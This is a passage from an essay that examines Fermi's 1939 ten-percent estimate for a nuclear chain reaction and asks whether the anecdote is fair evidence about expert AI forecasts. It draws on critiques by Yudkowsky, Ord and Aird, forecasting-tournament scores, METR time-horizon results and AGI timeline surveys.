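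Yudkowsky conceded the point in a second post, *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism* (2013). If every route to nuclear weapons went through uranium-235, he wrote, Fermi's ten percent "may have actually been justifiable", because such weapons were then almost impossible. He still couldn't see why the number should be ten percent rather than two or fifty. He asked readers for other cases in which scientists had been wrongly pessimistic but a smarter scientist could not have known better. He could think of only one other, Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Sun, which was far too low because nobody yet knew about nuclear energy.

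This concession was generous, but it rests partly on the wrong reason. Fermi can hardly have been thinking of the scarcity of uranium-235 in January, since Bohr didn't suggest until February that this was the isotope slow neutrons split, so that scarcity can't be what made his estimate reasonable. It does show that the favorable outcome depended on a lucky detail nobody could have deduced from general principles. A physicist who knew only that several unmeasured quantities all had to be favorable had grounds for caution, even without knowing which would be the most limiting.

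Yudkowsky's complaint that the number could as easily have been two or fifty percent is fair. Nothing in the physics of January 1939 pointed to ten percent specifically, and Fermi gave a round number when a colleague pressed him for one.

### The Earth had not blown up

Another defense of Fermi is that if uranium could sustain a chain reaction, the uranium in the ground should have exploded long ago. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares accuse Fermi's defenders of inventing such reasons for him. They write that the Earth's survival is only weak evidence against a chain reaction, because engineers can arrange atoms in ways that nature doesn't. They add that people can always find equally plausible arguments against true claims.

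The argument predates Fermi's defenders, though there is no sign that Fermi used it. Badash and colleagues quote a letter in which Rutherford told the chemist Arthur Smithells not to worry about atoms disintegrating, because if it were feasible "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". Frisch reasoned the same way about fission. When Christian Møller, a colleague in Copenhagen, suggested a chain reaction to him, Frisch concluded from the existence of uranium deposits that there could not be enough neutrons for one.

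Yudkowsky and Soares are right that Frisch's conclusion doesn't follow. Uranium ore is full of other elements that absorb neutrons, and it isn't surrounded by pure graphite. But the deposits do rule out the possibility that any large lump of uranium will react by itself. Suppose a physicist thought three cases equally likely: a chain reaction starts easily, it starts only with careful engineering, or it can't happen. The chance that it is possible is then two in three. The survival of the deposits eliminates the first case, and the chance falls to one in two. So the argument should have lowered a physicist's estimate somewhat, but on its own it is far from enough to justify ten percent.

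(Nature did in fact run a chain reaction once. About two billion years ago, when uranium-235 was several times as abundant as it is now, a deposit at Oklo in Gabon acted as a reactor for a very long time, without exploding. Nobody found out until 1972.)

Fermi gave a chain reaction a ten percent chance, and things with a ten percent chance do sometimes happen. So the other part of their criticism, that his arguments must have been bad because he was wrong, assumes too much.

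### What other physicists thought

Comparing Fermi with his colleagues is hard, because most of the opinions that survive from 1939 came after the discovery that fission releases neutrons, and many are about a bomb rather than a chain reaction. George Pegram, the head of Fermi's department, thought in March that a uranium explosive was unlikely but had to be investigated. Bohr discussed the question with Placzek, Wheeler and others at Princeton on 16 April and decided that a bomb was out of reach, because separating enough uranium-235 "would take the entire efforts of a country". About two weeks later he told the American Physical Society that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235 could in theory destroy everything for miles around a laboratory. He saw no contradiction between the two views, and there isn't one, because a bomb could be possible in theory and still require an effort as large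 as the Manhattan Project, which eventually cost two billion dollars.

In Britain, Rudolf Peierls published a paper on critical mass that summer only after satisfying himself that a chain reaction in ordinary uranium was very unlikely. Henry Tizard, the government's chief scientific adviser, felt that a bomb could not be made, according to Badash and colleagues, who do not mention the very long odds sometimes attributed to him. Frederick Lindemann, who usually disagreed with Tizard, agreed with him on this. Tizard and Lindemann were answering a harder question than Fermi's, and had more evidence than he did. In the spring of 1940 Frisch and Peierls calculated that a few kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb, so each had changed his mind within about a year.

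The letter that Szilard drafted and Einstein signed on 2 August 1939 is at the other extreme. It was meant to get President Roosevelt's attention. In the text on the Nuclear Museum website, Einstein calls it "almost certain" that a chain reaction could be achieved "in the immediate future", and calls bombs "much less certain". Nobody had yet measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons, and the first chain reaction was more than three years away.

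The most useful comparison is with the physicist G. P. Thomson of Imperial College, London, who in April gave a uranium power source an even chance and an explosive a much smaller one. He had just read the French paper, whose figure of 3.5 neutrons per fission was too high and would have made him too hopeful. But useful power is also harder to get than a chain reaction alone. If these two corrections roughly cancel, an even chance is a sensible estimate for a chain reaction, given that fission releases neutrons. In January that was still uncertain, so the estimate for then has to be multiplied by the chance that fission releases neutrons at all. If that chance was 60 percent, the January estimate is 30 percent.

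By that reckoning, Fermi's estimate was too low by a factor of about three. But a cautious physicist who had seen as many promising ideas fail as Szilard had with beryllium and indium could have given less weight to the surplus neutrons and reached ten percent without any mistake in the physics.

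## Is the story fair evidence about AI timelines?

Michael Aird agrees with most of what Ord and Yudkowsky conclude about expert forecasts, but doubts that their historical cases do much to support those conclusions. In his 2020 reply, *Failures in technology forecasting?*, he argues that Fermi may not have made a mistake. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a ten percent chance happen about one time in ten, and the chain reaction may have been one of those that did. We would need many more of Fermi's forecasts, picked without regard to how they turned out, to tell whether he was well calibrated.

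Aird thinks Fermi communicated badly, because most people would take "remote possibility" to mean far less than ten percent. A commenter called ESRogs agreed that the ten percent figure changes the story. Another commenter replied that it changes very little, because an expert who says "remote" and means ten percent misleads listeners as badly as one who is wrong, and listeners can't tell the two apart. The commenter's example was the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about AI safety to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The commenter argued that the debate would look very different if everyone knew that such remarks meant a ten percent chance of AGI. Aird largely accepted this, but pointed out that listeners can remedy bad communication by asking for a number, as Rabi did.

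The same commenter also called the exact figure a red herring, arguing that Fermi thought a chain reaction was more likely impossible than not, so he lacked most of the information that would have settled the question, and that this would be equally true if he had said 0.001 percent. That is a fair point about how hard such forecasts are, but the figure matters a great deal for judging how far to trust the forecaster next time. One view is that Fermi's probabilities were calibrated, and another is that the things he called unlikely happened half the time. A single success is five times as probable on the second view as on the first if he said ten percent (0.5 / 0.1), and 50,000 times as probable if he said 0.001 percent.

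### Picking the failures

Even five to one is too generous, because it assumes that someone drew the Fermi case at random. Take twenty forecasts of ten percent, all perfectly calibrated and independent of each other. The chance that at least one comes true is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

so a writer looking for a doubter who turned out wrong will probably find one. If such events really happened half the time, the writer would be almost certain to find one. The discovery therefore favors that view by only about 1.14 to 1. Someone who started at even odds between the two views should move to 83 percent after a success drawn at random, but only to 53 percent after one chosen because it was a success.

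Aird makes the same point about all the cases that Ord and Yudkowsky use. People looking for expert failures would be about as likely to find four if experts were right 99 percent of the time as if they were right 1 percent of the time. This holds if the pool of forecasts is large enough. Among a thousand forecasts that are each 99 percent likely to be right, the chance of at least four failures is about 99 percent.

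Fermi's own record shows this selection. He was too optimistic about uranium and water, but people don't retell that mistake as a warning about experts.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defended the chosen cases in a comment. He argued that if only about a hundred technologies have been really important, and aircraft and nuclear weapons are two of them, then at least 2 percent of important technologies took almost the whole world by surprise. He thought both might belong in the top twenty, which would raise the figure to 10 percent. This is the best use of the anecdotes in the thread, because it works even if the cases weren't chosen at random, as long as the number of important technologies is small. It supports the modest conclusion that surprise is common enough to plan for, but we can't infer from it how often experts are wrong when they call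 something unlikely. Kokotajlo also suggested a less biased sample, the technologies that the research group AI Impacts had selected because they broke sharply with earlier trends.

Rutherford's "moonshine" remark is harder to interpret than Fermi's estimate. Ord notes that it was partly self-defeating, because it irritated Szilard into looking for a way to prove it wrong. One of Aird's critics thought this made matters worse for experts, since nobody could have expected a dismissal to set off the discovery. Ord also mentions a suggestion that Rutherford knew better and was hiding what he saw as a possible weapon. Ord replies that the public statements of authorities would still be untrustworthy in that case. That is true, but Rutherford would have failed to be candid rather than made a bad forecast. There is also little reason to believe the suggestion, since Rutherford gave a similar reassurance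 in his letter to Smithells, where he had no public to mislead.

Another commenter objected that Aird had found a different excuse for every case: Rutherford provoked his own refutation, Fermi expressed himself badly, the bomb was a military secret, and Wright's remark was private. Most expert predictions of the twentieth century probably have flaws just as serious, so anyone who wants to can explain away every failure. Writing the questions down before anyone knows the answers, and then scoring all of them, avoids this problem.

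### A chain reaction is not much like AGI

Fermi was judging whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible at all, and in January 1939 nobody knew of one in nature. The human brain, by contrast, shows that matter can be generally intelligent, so people who expect AGI late or never mostly doubt that engineers can build it soon.

An experiment also answered the first part of Fermi's question within weeks, and physicists didn't have to rely on anyone's opinion. No single measurement would settle whether AGI has arrived, so forecasters have relied on people's judgments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes a 2022 tournament in which one question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026)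 describes the institute's later expert panel, which counts AGI as having arrived once more than half of the panelists agree that it exists. Forecasts on such questions are easy to misreport, because a prediction about what a panel will say is not quite a prediction about AI. The institute revised the post *Introducing LEAP* and the report behind it after critics found an error of this kind.

Gwern Branwen, a writer on forecasting and AI, argues in *Technology Forecasting* that pessimists tend to fix on one way a technology might come about and treat each step as necessary, when only one of many routes needs to work. This criticism applies to getting k up to 1, which physicists could try in several ways, but not to Fermi's doubt about whether fission released neutrons, since every route to a chain reaction in uranium depended on them. As far as anyone can tell, AGI looks more like the problem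 of raising k, so an argument that one approach will fail should change an AI timeline less than finding no neutrons would have changed Fermi's estimate.

Aird also notes that nuclear weapons work was secret and military from early on, whereas AI research in 2020 was, if anything, worryingly open. Harry Truman learned of the bomb only on becoming president, after less than three months as vice president. This difference weakens Yudkowsky's prediction that AGI could surprise everyone outside a project, but it doesn't affect the Fermi anecdote, because Fermi spoke before there was any secrecy. Kokotajlo replied that what matters is how open the research will be when the big advances come, and that it would probably be closed by then. He was partly right. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released, as Retraction Watch reported. Outsiders couldn't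 use the model, but they knew what it could do within months at most, sooner than outsiders learned about the pile in the squash court.

### Forecasts with a score

The 2022 tournament comes much closer to the evidence Aird wanted. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, some experts in a relevant field and others "superforecasters", who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease, and by September 2025 the institute could score 38 of the questions.

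Progress in AI surprised both groups. Three of the questions were about benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (reading long texts). A fourth was about when an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

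| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The superforecasters' average is almost exactly Fermi's ten percent, but here it covers four events, all of which happened, and the organizers chose the questions beforehand. If the events were independent, a calibrated forecaster who gave these probabilities would see all four happen about once in 32,000 times. They aren't independent, because a general improvement in language models raises all four scores together, so they count as somewhere between one surprise and four. Even so, they are stronger evidence that forecasters underrated AI than anything in the Fermi story.

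In this tournament the experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, so it doesn't show that experts are always the worst forecasters. In an earlier series of contests run by the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt, forecasters again underestimated benchmark progress, but according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) the experts underestimated it more. The same review describes FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems that were mathematicians' best guesses at what AI couldn't solve. Within months of its release in November 2024, the top score rose from 2 to 25 percent.

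Aird's critic doubted that experts who dismiss AGI would give it anywhere near ten percent if pressed for a number. On a tournament question that is still open, the experts gave Bostrom's announcement by 2030 a 9 percent chance, and the superforecasters gave it 1 percent. People who join a tournament about existential risk may take AGI more seriously than most researchers do, so the critic could still be right about Ng.

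### Errors in the other direction

Experts overestimated progress on the tournament's climate questions, which is evidence that they don't generally underrate new technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The median expert also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, sixty times the actual 0.01 million. The superforecasters were also too optimistic, but less so, forecasting $4.50 and 0.32 million tonnes. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate on these climate questions.

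Across all 38 questions, the average participant did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen, which favors such rules. Accuracy on these questions also wasn't associated with any particular view of long-term risk, so we can't use the scores to decide whose forecasts for later in the century to believe.

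People have also overrated AI itself. In 2025 METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on software they knew well, randomly allowing or forbidding AI tools on each of 246 tasks. The programmers expected the tools to cut their time by 24 percent, and the economists and machine learning researchers METR consulted expected cuts of nearly 40 percent. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, yet the programmers still believed afterwards that it had saved them time.

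In an early 2026 follow-up to this trial, METR's estimates pointed toward a speedup, though METR considered them unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. The original trial is a good example of experts expecting too much from a technology at a given moment, but poor evidence that they expected too much from AI in general, since the tools improved within a year.

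### Moving dates

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run a three-year panel that repeatedly questions the same experts. In the second round, 277 experts, including computer scientists, economists, and people from industry and policy think tanks, answered between 18 August and 15 September 2025 (*Wave 2*, 2025). One question asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematics problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. The median expert gave this a 60 percent chance by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

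A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, came with the help of AI in November 2026. The experts were right that it would probably happen, but they seem to have expected it much later. Spread evenly over the years to 2040, their 60 percent leaves only about 5 percent for the first fourteen months. This is the kind of mistake about timing that Yudkowsky wanted the Fermi story to illustrate, and here somebody wrote the forecast down in advance. (It is still one question picked from a long list because of its outcome, so it deserves some of the same suspicion as the chain reaction.)

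A question about software had a similar result. METR measures AI systems by their time horizon, which is the length of the tasks they can complete at a given success rate, counted in hours of skilled human work. In a survey round that opened on 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how long the horizon would be at an 80 percent success rate by the end of the year. It was 1.5 hours at the time, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four fifths of the growth the experts expected by December had occurred in under three weeks.

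The same experts predicted that AI would reach an 80 percent time horizon of eight hours in 2030, and the superforecasters predicted 2028. METR reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. That rate is for the 50 percent horizon, which measures tasks that systems complete half the time, but if the 80 percent horizon had grown as fast from May, it would have passed eight hours by October 2026.

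Experts' forecasts about AI aren't always too low. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecasts in its survey for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much attention the public would pay to AI. And when experts disagree, some of them will be right whatever happens. In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need ten to fifteen years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. The institute reported the outcome in 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. This could be told as another Fermi story or as one about an expert who saw it coming, depending on which of the two is quoted. Murphy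 and colleagues found that disagreement between experts made up about half of the variation in their panel's forecasts, so one expert's opinion is a poor guide even to what experts think.

Forecasts of AGI itself have moved closer. In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues that Yudkowsky cited, the median researcher's date was 2061, and in their 2023 survey it was 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether researchers were responding to real progress or repeating an old habit of placing AGI fifteen to twenty-five years away. The habit can't explain the whole change, because 2061 was 45 years away in 2016. But it may explain where the dates have settled. The 2023 median was 24 years away, and in the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's experts said 2050, also 24 years away. The two groups were different and answered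 differently worded questions, so the match may be a coincidence.

The 2050 figure also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 percent likely. Without that assumption, the forecast is roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050 and 20 percent by 2039.

People who run AI laboratories expect AGI much sooner than the panel does. In October 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected it within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal. The next month, his co-founder Shane Legg gave "Minimal AGI" a 65 percent chance before 2028, according to Digg. Some of the gap comes from definitions. The panel's AGI has to outperform nine in ten professionals on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Legg's "minimal" version may not have to meet that standard. Hassabis and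 Legg also know more than most panelists about unreleased systems, and have more to gain if people believe AGI is close.
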